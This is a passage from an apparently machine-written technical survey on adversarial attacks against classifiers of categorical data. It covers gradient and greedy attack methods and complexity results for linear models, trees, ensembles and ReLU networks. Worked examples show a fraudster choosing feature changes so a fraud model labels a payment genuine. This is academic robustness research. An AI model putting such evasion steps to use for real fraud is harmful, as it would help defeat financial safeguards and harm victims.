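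Gradient estimates for single substitutions also miss interactions between features. In the four-feature payment from the previous section, most of the rise in the loss from changing the merchant and the card type came from their interaction. Suppose the model computes this interaction by multiplying the one-hot entries for "office supplier" and "corporate card". Both entries are 0 in the original payment, so the product's derivative with respect to each is also 0, and the gradient leaves out the interaction. Adding the estimates for the two changes gives a rise of about 0.04, the lowest of all six pairs of features, but the true rise is 0.86, the highest.

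HotFlip reduces this problem by recomputing the gradient after each change. After changing the merchant, for example, the attacker would see the interaction because the product now has a nonzero slope with respect to the card type. Each new estimate still extrapolates across a whole substitution, however. The attacker can also run the classifier on the highest-rated substitutions and compare their exact losses. This catches overestimates but misses good substitutions whose estimates were too low to make the shortlist.

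These errors did not stop HotFlip from fooling its news classifier on most items. A news item has many possible character changes, so an attacker can miss the best one and still find one that works. Hummel and colleagues instead edited spam messages without consulting the model. They applied a fixed sequence of misspellings, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase, and no message changed from "spam" to "ham" (legitimate). They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or text. But they optimised the image attack and not the text edits, so their results can't separate the effect of input type from that of optimisation.

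### Rounding a fractional record

Instead of rating substitutions, an attacker can give each feature *d* fractional weights, one per category, that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The attacker adjusts the weights by following the gradient, then gives each feature the category with the largest weight.

Rounding a mixture of two categories to a single category can undo the entire increase in loss that the optimisation achieved. Suppose that moving a fraction *t* of the way from one category to the other raises the loss by 4*t*(1 − *t*). The increase is 1 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends. Gradient steps lead to the midpoint, and rounding to either category returns the loss to its original value.

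Fractions also make the budget hard to enforce. The total weight moved away from the original categories is a simple continuous substitute for the number of changes. An attack on an IPS sequence could move a tenth of the weight at each of the 20 steps, for a total of two. Every step would keep a weight of 0.9 on its original action, so rounding would restore the original sequence.

Something similar happens with pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the smallest number of input values that an attack must change. The exact count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth sum in which a change of size δ contributes δ²/(δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. When they tested this sum alone, the attack altered every input value slightly. They therefore set all changes below a threshold to zero after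 each step, and raise the threshold as long as the image still fools the classifier.

Zhong and Liu describe the same weakness in two earlier attacks, SparseFool and GreedyFool, which change few pixels but don't strictly limit the number. Both perform drastically worse when their results are projected onto a fixed number of pixels. This finding concerns enforcing a budget after the optimisation, and doesn't measure how much an attack loses by rounding one-hot vectors. Xu and colleagues avoid rounding by treating each category's weight as a probability and sampling whole categories.

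### Moving to the nearest category

Embeddings seem to let an attacker avoid working with one-hot vectors, since an embedding's entries can be any real numbers. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to a feature's embedding, moves the embedding along the gradient, and selects the category with the nearest embedding.

Suppose the three merchants have these embeddings:

| Merchant | Embedding | Difference from jeweller | Estimated change in loss |
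|---|---|---|---|
| Jeweller | (0.8, −1.3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Pharmacy | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−1.4, 1.7) | 1.42 |
| Petrol station | (2.0, −1.6) | (1.2, −0.3) | −0.06 |

If the gradient at the jeweller's embedding is (0.2, 1.0), taking its dot product with each difference gives the last column. For the pharmacy, this is 0.2 × (−1.4) + 1.0 × 1.7 = 1.42. HotFlip derived the same estimates from the one-hot vector.

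The closest category to the jeweller is the petrol station, and their embeddings are 1.24 apart. The jeweller's embedding must move at least 0.62 before another category is nearer. If an attack takes steps shorter than this and selects the nearest category after each one, it selects the jeweller every time.

A long step can lead to the wrong category. Both gradient entries are positive, so a sign step of size 1 moves the jeweller's embedding to (1.8, −0.3). The nearest merchant to that point is the petrol station, at a distance of 1.32, while the pharmacy is 2.5 away. The attack therefore selects the petrol station, which has a negative estimate, although the pharmacy has a large positive one. The nearest embedding may lie in a direction that lowers the loss.

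According to Yang and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues attacked text in 2016 by perturbing embeddings along the signs of the gradient and moving to the closest word. Yang and colleagues tested a related method, projected FGSM, which picks features at random and replaces each word with the one whose difference from the original best matches the gradient's signs. They rate its success as "low" and their own Greedy Attack's as "highest".

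The random choice of features explains at least part of that low rating. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that applied the same replacement rule to the features with the largest gradients. On a classifier that sorts questions and answers by topic, this version succeeded more often than their Gumbel Attack, which trains a separate network to choose the changes. Projection to a category may therefore work reasonably well on text if the attacker chooses the right words to replace.

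Xu and colleagues point out that many defences for text assume that similar words have nearby embeddings, and that this assumption is hard to extend to general categorical data. If similar categories don't have nearby embeddings, there is no particular reason to expect the nearest category to be a good replacement. An attacker with access to the gradient can instead rate every category by the estimate in the table's last column, which would select the pharmacy.

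### Choosing pixels compared with choosing categories

The attacker must choose which features to change and which values to give them. The first choice also arises for images when an attacker may alter only a few pixels. Research on these sparse attacks shows which part of the difficulty is specific to categories.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early sparse attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA computes how each pixel affects the output for every label, not just the overall loss. According to *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey, it uses these effects to reject pixels that would lower the target label's output or raise the combined output of the other labels. It then selects the most relevant of the remaining pixels, raises or lowers their intensity, and repeats. On MNIST, Papernot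 and colleagues reached a chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel and does not use gradients. Each candidate change consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack searches for a good candidate by differential evolution, starting with 400 random ones. In each of up to 100 rounds, it creates 400 new candidates by adding and scaling the numbers of existing ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the classifier closer to the wrong label. On the original test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack fooled three networks on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of images.

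This search works without gradients, but it requires values with a meaningful order. A colour value halfway between two successful ones is likely to have a similar effect. But combining merchants 1 and 3 in the same way might produce merchant 2, which has no particular relation to either.

Sparse-PGD explicitly separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of how much to change them. Zhong and Liu write the change to an image as δ = *p* ⊙ *m*, where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The mask *m* contains a 1 for each pixel the attack may change and a 0 for every other pixel, and *p* contains the size of each change.

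Each selected pixel can take any value in the valid range, so the attack finds *p* as PGD does, by adjusting it along the sign of the gradient. The mask is harder to find. Zhong and Liu give every pixel a continuous score, update the scores by gradient steps and set the mask to 1 for the ε pixels with the highest scores. A small change in the scores usually leaves their order, and so the mask, unchanged. The attack therefore tends to get stuck, so it restarts with random scores if the mask stays the same for three consecutive rounds without success.

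Cinà and colleagues compared several sparse attacks on the same classifiers. The table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The attacks could change 24, 50 or 100 of its 3,072 inputs (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels). PGD-*l*₀ is the version of PGD that uses projection to limit the number of changed inputs, and Sparse-RS is a random search that doesn't use gradients.

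| Attack | 24 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-*l*₀ | 38.18% | 59.67% | 87.19% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.51% | 86.59% | 94.28% |
| Sparse-PGD, version that also updates unselected pixels | 66.33% | 91.07% | 99.75% |
| σ-zero | 77.08% | 95.33% | 99.95% |

Random search beats PGD-*l*₀ at all three budgets, so following the gradient and projecting is a poor way to choose which inputs to change, even when every input is continuous. Better gradient methods overcome much of this problem. σ-zero, searching for the fewest changes that would fool this classifier, changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values. It does not guarantee the minimum, which is NP-hard to find.

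A single gradient step is much less useful for sparse attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* describes training against Sparse-PGD (2025) with one step instead of the usual 20, to save computation. The resulting models were only weakly robust to stronger sparse attacks.

These methods could help to select which features to change in a categorical record, since an attack can score each feature and keep the highest-scoring ones. They help much less with choosing the new values. After Sparse-PGD has selected a pixel, it can try a value of 0.6, find that the loss is still rising and move to 0.61. The 1,102 alternative actions for a selected step in an IPS sequence have no such order, so the attacker must try them or rely on estimates. If the effect of one action depends on another, the attacker may need to try combinations.

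The number of values a feature can take therefore determines how closely a categorical attack resembles a sparse pixel attack. In the health records, choosing the cells also determines their new values, because a cell can only be flipped. In IPS, at the other extreme, most of the work is choosing the actions.

### What counts as a small change

For images, a small change usually means one that people can't see. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label a classifier gave a photograph by altering each pixel by at most ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Mądry and colleagues use the *l*∞ limit to capture visual similarity, though they call for research into more comprehensive measures.

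Sparse pixel attacks lose some of this invisibility. Su and colleagues do not limit how much a selected pixel can change, and they note that changing about 4% of the pixels, as JSMA does, can be obvious to people. But a few coloured dots rarely alter what a photograph shows.

Replacing a category can change a record's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". Only one word is different, but the review is now negative, so a classifier is right to change its label.

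To avoid such cases, Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted word replacements in film reviews. A word and its replacement needed similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they could not be two forms of the same word. The attack also could not replace very common function words. Under these rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two replacements for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Character changes in news items needed fewer restrictions, because readers can usually recognise a misspelled word. These changes lowered people's median accuracy in sorting the items only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

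Yang and colleagues replaced words in film reviews without such rules, choosing from the 500 most frequent words. They then asked people to classify reviews on which both attacks had succeeded. Human accuracy fell by 10.5% for Greedy Attack and 7.5% for Gumbel Attack, while the classifier's accuracy fell by 75% and 25% when the attacks changed two words. Most of the changes therefore fooled the classifier without misleading people, but the drop in human accuracy suggests that some made the reviews unclear or changed their meaning.

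Whether a substitution can change the correct answer depends on what the label describes. A fraudulent payment remains fraudulent if the fraudster routes it through a pharmacy, and deleting a diagnosis code does not change whether the patient will develop heart failure. By contrast, the sentiment of a review depends on its words, and the label of a DNA fragment in Splice depends on its letters. Introns almost always begin with GT and end with AG, so changing one of these letters can remove the boundary that the classifier is supposed to find.

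## For which classifiers is the best attack hard to compute?

Checking every candidate soon becomes impossible as the budget grows, but for some classifiers a short calculation gives the best attack. For others, probably no fast method finds it on every record. The difference comes mostly from how the features interact.

### When every feature contributes separately

Suppose a classifier has two labels, and its score is a constant plus one term per feature:

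*s*(*x*′) = *b* + *t*₁(*x*′₁) + … + *t*ₙ(*x*′ₙ)

Logistic regression on one-hot vectors has this form, because it gives each category a weight and adds up the weights of the categories present. So do naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent once the label is known, and weighted sums of decision stumps, trees that test only one feature.

An attacker who wants the lowest score can find the best attack in three steps:

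1. For each feature, find the value with the lowest term.
2. Note the feature's gain *g*ᵢ, which is how far that value lowers the score.
3. Change the ε features with the largest gains, leaving out any with a gain of zero.

No attack within the budget does better than the one in step 3. Changing a set of features lowers the score by at most the sum of their gains, and for any ε features that sum is at most the sum of the ε largest gains. The attack in step 3 lowers the score by exactly that amount.

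The attacker computes the original score and the score after each of the *n*(*d* − 1) single changes, then sorts the results. For an IPS sequence, this takes 22,041 evaluations, whatever the budget. The attacker can use the model's probabilities instead of its scores, because all the single changes start from the same record and both measures rank them in the same order.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this method for perceptrons, which are linear classifiers with a threshold. They study explanations of a classifier's decisions, such as the smallest change that would get a paper accepted after an automated system rejected it. Their "minimum change required" problem is to decide whether changing at most *k* features can alter the label, which is also the attacker's problem with a budget of *k*. Each feature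 has two values, so it can change in only one way, and they flip the *k* features that contribute most to the current label.

In the payment example, the separate gains are 1.2, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, so these steps select country and device. They miss the best pair, merchant and card type, because those two features interact.

An attacker can reduce any classifier with gradients to the easy case by replacing its score with a linear estimate. Lei and colleagues prove that each feature then has its own weight, so sorting the features by weight solves the resulting problem exactly. This gives the best attack on the estimate, but it may not be the best attack on the classifier, because the estimate leaves out interactions between features.

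With more than two labels, a classifier may have a separate additive score for each label. Subtracting the true label's score from a wrong label's score gives a margin that is also a sum of one term per feature. The attacker can therefore find the best untargeted attack by sorting the features once for each wrong label and keeping the attack with the largest margin. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder, because that label has to score higher than all the others at once.

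### A reduction from subset sum

Lei and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one.

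Lei and colleagues start from subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 22. The reduction builds a record with four features, one for each number. A feature's original value contributes its number to a total, and every replacement contributes 0, so changing a feature deletes its number. The classifier's score is

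−(total − 22)²

This score is 0 if the remaining numbers add up to 22, and negative otherwise. The attacker wants to make it as high as possible.

| Numbers deleted | Total of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | −169 |
| 4 | 31 | −81 |
| 7 | 28 | −36 |
| 9 | 26 | −16 |
| 15 | 20 | −4 |
| 4 and 9 | 22 | 0 |

The best attack deletes 4 and 9, which leaves 7 + 15 = 22. The attacker can reach a score of 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target, so a method that always found the highest score would solve subset sum. Four numbers give only 16 sets to check, but each extra number doubles the count.

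The features interact because the score squares their total, which creates a product term for every pair. Deleting 15 is the best single change, but the best attack doesn't include it. Once 15 is deleted, the total is below 22, and deleting anything else makes the score worse.

### Does a convex classifier suffice?

Lei and colleagues also say that the problem is NP-hard for some convex classifiers, whose scores curve upwards like a bowl, but their appendix does not show this. They maximize the squared distance from the target, which is convex, but the reduction requires minimizing it. With positive numbers, the largest distance is easy to find because it comes from keeping either all the numbers or none. In the example, these give totals of 35 and 0, and 0 is further from 22. The score needed for the reduction, −(total − 22)², is concave, like an upside-down bowl.

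The claim is still true, and a small addition to the score repairs the proof. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the attacker keeps number *i* and 0 if the attacker deletes it. Then *x*ᵢ² − *x*ᵢ is 0 either way, so the classifier can add any multiple of it without changing the score of a valid record. But between 0 and 1, the added term curves upwards. Using a multiple of 4² + 7² + 9² + 15² = 371 for every feature makes the whole score convex, and the attacker still faces the same subset-sum problem.

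This works because an attacker on categorical data can never use the points between two categories. Similarly, the concave version is hard only because the attacker must keep or remove each number whole. If the attacker could keep a fraction of each number, keeping 22/35 of every one would immediately give a total of 22.

The reduction has two further limits. It lets the attacker change every feature, so it doesn't show whether the best attack is hard to compute with a small budget. It also needs large numbers. A computer can solve subset sum by keeping a list of every total it can reach so far and updating the list for each new number. If the numbers are whole and have at most, say, three digits, the list stays short and the method is fast. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers can have more digits as more numbers are added.

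The same four numbers show why targeted attacks can be hard even when every label's score is additive. Suppose a classifier has three labels, with these scores:

- label A: total − 22.5
- label B: 21.5 − total
- label C: 0

The original total is 35, so the classifier chooses A. An untargeted attack is easy, since deleting 15 brings the total to 20 and changes the label to B. But the classifier chooses C only if the total is between 21.5 and 22.5, so an attacker who wants C has to solve a subset sum problem.

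### Decision trees

The best attack can be easy to find even when features interact. A decision tree tests one feature of the record at each branching point, and later tests depend on earlier results, so its features can interact strongly. Barceló and colleagues find the smallest change in polynomial time, both for trees and for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that branches may rejoin. No path in these diagrams tests the same feature twice.

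The method works up from the leaves of the decision tree, where the tree assigns its labels. A leaf gets 0 if its label differs from the record's current one, because no further changes are needed, and infinity otherwise. Each question then gets whichever is smaller, the number reached by following the record's own answer or 1 plus the number reached by changing it. The number at the top of the tree is the fewest changes that alter the label.

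Suppose a small tree labels a payment genuine only if the merchant is an office supplier and the card is corporate, and a payment meets neither condition. At the card question, keeping the payment's current value leads to "fraud", which is scored as infinity, while changing the card leads to "genuine" with 1 change. At the merchant question above it, keeping the current value also leads to "fraud", while changing the merchant adds 1 more change. The number at the top is therefore 2, the fewest changes that get the payment labeled genuine.

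When features have many values, the attacker can check the tree's leaves instead. For each leaf with a wrong label, the attacker counts the features whose current values block the path to it, then chooses the leaf with the lowest count. This is fast because the tree's paths cover every combination of values that affects its output. A tree with a thousand leaves requires at most a thousand checks, however many records are possible.

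### Neural networks

Barceló and colleagues prove that the minimum-change problem is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, for neural networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed attack by running the network. They prove that it is NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points in a graph that touches every line between points.

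A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the idea. Suppose every feature of a fraudulent payment has a suspicious value, written 0, and a harmless alternative, written 1. Each hidden unit is an alarm for a pair of features *u* and *v*:

max(0, 1 − *x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ)

The alarm is 1 while both features are suspicious, and 0 once the fraudster changes either one. The network outputs "genuine" only if every alarm is 0.

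Suppose a classifier has three alarms, one for country and device, one for device and merchant, and one for merchant and card type, and changing either feature in a pair silences its alarm. A fraudster can silence all three by changing the device and the merchant, but not by changing only one feature. If each feature is a point and each alarm is a line joining two points, the fraudster is looking for a smallest vertex cover, which is a smallest set of points that touches every line. No known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every graph.

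This is stronger evidence of hardness than the subset-sum reduction, because the weights are all 1 or −1, so the hardness does not come from long numbers, and because it partly depends on the budget. Barceló and colleagues also note that their hardness proof needs only a few layers.

In the alarm network, the fraudster knows the best value for each feature and only has to choose which features to change. Choosing the values can be hard too, even once the features are chosen. Barceló and colleagues also consider the case where a fixed set of features may take any values and the rest of the record stays the same. For neural networks, checking that no combination of values changes the label is coNP-complete, so deciding whether some combination does is NP-complete. For perceptrons and decision diagrams, the check takes polynomial time.

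*Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies the reverse problem of finding the largest number of features that can change while the label stays the same. Again, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for perceptrons and decision diagrams, and is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

### Forests of small trees

Practical tree models usually combine many trees. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, analyse ensembles in which each tree has one vote and the majority decides. Like Barceló and colleagues, they study two-valued features and the smallest change that flips a prediction.

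If every tree in the ensemble tests only one feature, the number of votes for a label is a sum of one term per feature, so sorting gives the best attack. Finding the best attack becomes NP-hard when each tree may test two features. Ordyniak and colleagues show this by a reduction from clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains *k* points all joined to one another.

The following example uses their construction for four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with a budget of three. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are joined to one another, and *d* is joined only to *c*. The pairs without a line are *a*–*d* and *b*–*d*. The ensemble has 21 trees, so the attacker needs 11 votes for "genuine":

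- For each of the two unjoined pairs, four identical trees vote "genuine" unless the attacker changes both features.
- For each of the four features, one tree votes "genuine" if the attacker changes that feature.
- Nine trees always vote "fraud".

The original record gets 8 votes for "genuine". Changing *a*, *b* and *c* adds three votes and loses none, which gives 11 and flips the label. Changing *a*, *c* and *d* also adds three votes, but it loses the votes of the four trees for the pair *a*–*d* and ends with 7. An attack with three changes succeeds only if the three features are all joined to one another. The general construction repeats each unjoined pair's tree once for every feature, so that changing both features of even one unjoined pair loses more votes than the attacker can gain.

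The best attack on a tree ensemble is feasible to compute if there are few trees. Ordyniak and colleagues merge the ensemble into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Three trees with 50 leaves each become one tree with at most 125,000 leaves, for which the smallest change is easy to compute. A hundred such trees could produce up to 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, leaves, so the method is useless for a forest of ordinary size.

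All these hardness results also apply to categorical data. A two-valued feature is a categorical feature with *d* = 2, so a method that worked for every categorical classifier would also work for these classifiers.

### Is it a knapsack problem?

Bao and colleagues call the attacker's task "intrinsically a NP-hard knapsack problem". In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the set of items with the highest total value within a weight limit. The comparison suggests that an attack is hard because the attacker has to choose the best set of changes within a limited budget.

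When all the items weigh the same, however, filling the bag is easy, because it is enough to take the most valuable ones. Bao and colleagues limit the number of changed features, so every change has a weight of 1. If the gains also add up, the attacker only has to sort them. The problem is NP-hard in general because their definition allows any classifier, including those whose features interact. Bao and colleagues infer the hardness from categories being unordered and mutually exclusive, and cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues for it, but the best attack on an additive classifier that takes the same categories as input is easy to find.

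Choosing which features to change becomes a knapsack problem when the changes have different costs. Suppose the gains from changing a payment's features add up, and changing the country costs 5, the device 3 and the merchant 2. With a budget of 5, the fraudster can change the country for a gain of 1.2, or the device and the merchant for a total gain of 1.5. Sorting by gain alone would select the country, which is the worse option.

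Even this version is easy to solve when the costs are small whole numbers. The attacker goes through the features one at a time, keeping a table of the largest gain for each total cost up to the limit. This takes about *n* × *d* steps per unit of the limit. This method would work for Allagan and colleagues' phishing-site costs, which ranged from 1 to 8, if the classifier's score were additive. Knapsack is NP-hard only when both the costs and the gains may have many digits.

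The same table also works when features interact only within small groups. In the payment, merchant and card type form one group, while country and device each stand alone. Changing one feature in the merchant and card group gives a gain of 0.5, and changing both gives 3.4. Changing the country gives 1.2, and changing the device gives 1.0. With a budget of two, the best attack changes the merchant and card type. With a budget of three, it also changes the country, for a total gain of 4.6. The only step that can require much computation is trying all combinations of values within a group, and this is fast if the groups are small.

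Ordyniak and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for classifiers written as circuits of logical gates. Their result uses rank-width, a measure that is low when the circuit's wiring is close to a tree and high when it is tangled. For any fixed rank-width and fixed number of majority votes in the circuit, finding the smallest change takes polynomial time. So whether the best attack is hard to compute depends on the pattern of the interactions as well as on whether there are any.

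### Small budgets

NP-hardness does not show that a classifier is safe, because the hardness results concern budgets that can grow with the number of features. With a fixed budget of ε, there are at most about (*nd*)^ε candidates, which is polynomial in *n* and *d*. For two-valued features, Ordyniak and colleagues state that trying all sets of at most *k* features finds the smallest change in about *n*^*k* runs of any polynomial-time classifier.

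That may still be far too many to check, as with five changes to an IPS sequence. Parameterised complexity, which treats the budget separately from the rest of the input, is used to study whether the budget has to appear in the exponent of *n*. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that is at most *f*(ε) times a fixed power of the input's size. The function *f* may grow very fast, but the power doesn't depend on ε.

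Such a method exists for the alarm network. The fraudster picks any alarm that is still on. One of its two features has to change, so the fraudster tries both options and continues from each. Each option uses one change, so ε changes give at most 2^ε branches, however many features the network has. Six changes give at most 64 branches, compared with about 4 × 10³² ways to choose six cells in the grid of a health record.

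Ordyniak and colleagues extend this idea to decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules where the first matching rule decides the label. For each rule that assigns a different label, their method makes the changes needed for the record to match it. If an earlier rule still matches, one of that rule's features must change as well, and the method tries each in turn. If no rule mentions more than *a* features, there are at most *a*^ε branches per rule. With three features per rule and a budget of six, that is at most 729 branches per rule.

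When rules can be of any length, this advantage disappears. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is then W[2]-hard in the size of the change, and that for majority votes of trees it is W[1]-hard, even if every tree is small. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard and W[2]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, and clique is a standard example of a W[1]-hard problem. For these classifiers, the exponent of *n* probably has to grow with the budget. The results do not show that it must equal the budget, so a method could still be much faster than trying every candidate.

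Finding the best attack on ReLU networks is at least as hard as finding it for long rules. A hidden unit that subtracts any number of features from 1 stays on until the attacker changes at least one of them. Turning off every such unit with few changes is the hitting set problem, from which Ordyniak and colleagues derive their result for long rules.

Barceló and colleagues find that the difficulty also depends on a network's depth. They compare networks whose weights have few digits, using a hierarchy of complexity classes similar to W[1] and W[2] but based on majority votes. If the levels of this hierarchy differ, as researchers assume, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

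| Classifier | Finding the fewest changes that alter the label | Effect of a small budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of one term per feature, two labels | Polynomial (sort the gains) | None needed |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial (compare the leaves) | None needed |
| Decision list, at most *a* conditions per rule | NP-hard | About *a*^ε branches per rule |
| Decision list, rules of any length | NP-hard | Exponent probably grows with ε |
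| Majority vote of many small trees | NP-hard | Exponent probably grows with ε |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Exponent probably grows with ε |

All these results describe the worst case. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, and a trained fraud model may be very different from a network built to encode a graph. The attacker also doesn't need the best attack, since any candidate that changes the label is enough. HotFlip, for example, usually fooled its news classifier without any guarantee of finding the best changes.

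Hardness can be a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. To show that a record is safe, the defender has to rule out every candidate attack, and a failed search doesn't do that. For classifiers in the lower rows of the table, probably no fast method can determine whether a record is safe in every case.

### Continuous attacks are not easy either

Finding the best attack on a ReLU network is NP-hard for continuous inputs too, even though gradient attacks on images run quickly. The four numbers from the subset-sum example are enough to show this. The hardness therefore doesn't come from categories alone.

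Suppose a network has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Each starts at 0.5, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.5. The network's score is

−|4*x*₁ + 7*x*₂ + 9*x*₃ + 15*x*₄ − 22| − (sum over all inputs of the smaller of *x*ᵢ and 1 − *x*ᵢ)

ReLU units can compute both parts. For example, |*z*| is max(0, *z*) + max(0, −*z*). The score starts at −6.5, and the label changes if the score reaches 0. Neither part can be positive, so the attacker needs both to be 0. The second part is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the first is then 0 only if the chosen numbers add up to 22. An attacker who could always find the best continuous attack could therefore solve subset sum.

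PGD avoids this difficulty by looking only for a local maximum. In practice, images and categorical features therefore differ in how well such approximate methods work.

The best attack on a linear classifier with two labels is easy to compute for both pixels and categorical features. One FGSM step finds it for pixels within an *l*∞ limit, and sorting the features by gain finds it for categorical features.

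### What an attacker can learn from queries

NP-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm for the best attack only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven, and it concerns attackers who can see the whole classifier. For a black-box attacker, a simple counting argument gives a limit without any unproven assumption.

Suppose *N* candidates are within the budget, and the classifier gives the same correct output for all but one, which it misclassifies. The attacker knows that this exception exists but not which candidate it is. Until the attacker queries the exception, each query returns the same output and rules out only the candidate queried. While two candidates remain untried, either could be the exception, so the attacker needs *N* − 1 queries to be certain of identifying it.

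Random guessing doesn't avoid this limit. If the exception is equally likely to be any candidate, *q* queries find it with a probability of at most *q*/*N*. An IPS sequence has about 231 million candidates with one or two changes, so a million queries would succeed about 0.4% of the time. Confidence scores don't help either, because they are the same for every candidate except the exception.

In the worst case, then, the number of queries a black-box attacker needs grows exponentially with the budget, as fast as the number of candidates. No method can therefore guarantee success with substantially fewer queries than an exhaustive search.

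An attacker who can read the model's parameters may do much better. Suppose the exception is a payment with an office supplier and a corporate card. One hidden unit can detect it by adding the two one-hot entries and subtracting 1, which gives a positive result only when both are present. The attacker can find the two categories by reading the unit's weights, but not from the gradient at the original payment, because the unit is off there and small changes leave it off.

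Few trained classifiers are likely to be this uninformative. Changing one feature usually moves the confidence score a little, and an attacker can use that movement to decide what to try next.

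## When does changing one feature at a time work?

An attacker who cannot check every combination of changes can use greedy search, which builds an attack one change at a time. In each round, it tries every possible next change and keeps the one that raises the objective most, until the budget runs out. On an IPS sequence with a budget of two, it tries 22,040 substitutions in the first round and 19 × 1,102 = 20,938 in the second, while an exhaustive search would try about 231 million pairs. Greedy search can miss the best attack when changes that have little effect individually have a large effect in combination.

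### Greedy search on the payment

In the payment example, the fraudster wants to bring the fraud score from 3 to below 0 with two changes. Greedy search compares these scores:

| Round | Country | Device | Merchant | Card type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2, with the country changed | – | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Greedy search changes the country, then the device, and stops at a score of 0.8. The model still gives the payment a 69% chance of being fraud and blocks it. The best pair, merchant and card type, reaches −0.4. Greedy search misses this pair because both features rank last in both rounds. Changing either one lowers the score by an extra 2.5 only after the fraudster has changed the other.

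With a budget of three, greedy search also changes the merchant and reaches 0.3, which is still classified as fraud. With a budget of four, it adds the card type, which now lowers the score by 2.9, and reaches −2.6. It needs four changes even though two are enough. The fraudster could then undo the changes to the country and the device, which would raise the score to −0.4 but keep the label "genuine". Since the budget limits only the final record the fraudster submits, a search that exceeds the budget and then undoes the changes it doesn't need would find the best pair here.

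Greedy search always finds the best attack in two cases. If the features contribute separately to the score, the best attack makes the changes with the largest individual gains, and greedy search picks these in order. If only one feature may be changed, the first round compares every possible change.

### Diminishing returns

Between these easy cases and the payment lies a class of problems where greedy search may miss the best attack but can't miss it by much. As before, *f*(*S*) is the highest value of the objective that the attacker can reach by changing only features in the set *S*. The function *f* is submodular if a feature adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For any sets *X* ⊆ *Y* and any feature *i* outside *Y*,

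*f*(*X* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*Y*)

Lei and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that involves only pairs of features. For any set of features already available to the attacker, the gains from adding each of two more features separately must sum to at least the gain from adding both.

When changes have overlapping effects, a change can add less after others have been made. Suppose a fraud model counts six warning signs. Changing the device clears signs 1, 2 and 3, changing the merchant clears signs 4, 5 and 6, and changing the country clears signs 1, 2, 4 and 5. Changing the device clears three signs by itself but only one after the country has been changed, because signs 1 and 2 are already cleared. If only two features may be changed, greedy search, which picks the change that clears the most remaining signs at each step, starts with the country and ends with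 five signs cleared. Changing the device and merchant instead clears all six.

The original payment violates the condition. Changing only the merchant lowers the score by 0.5, and changing only the card type lowers it by 0.4, but changing both lowers it by 3.4, which is more than the sum of 0.9.

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if *f* is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The attacker's *f* never falls, so the guarantee holds if *f* is submodular.

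The proof bounds the gap between greedy search's current value and the best value within the budget. Adding all the features of the best set to the current set would close this gap. The best set has at most ε features, and under submodularity their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them must close 1/ε of it or more. Greedy search picks a feature that does at least as well. After ε rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/ε)^ε of the original, which is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

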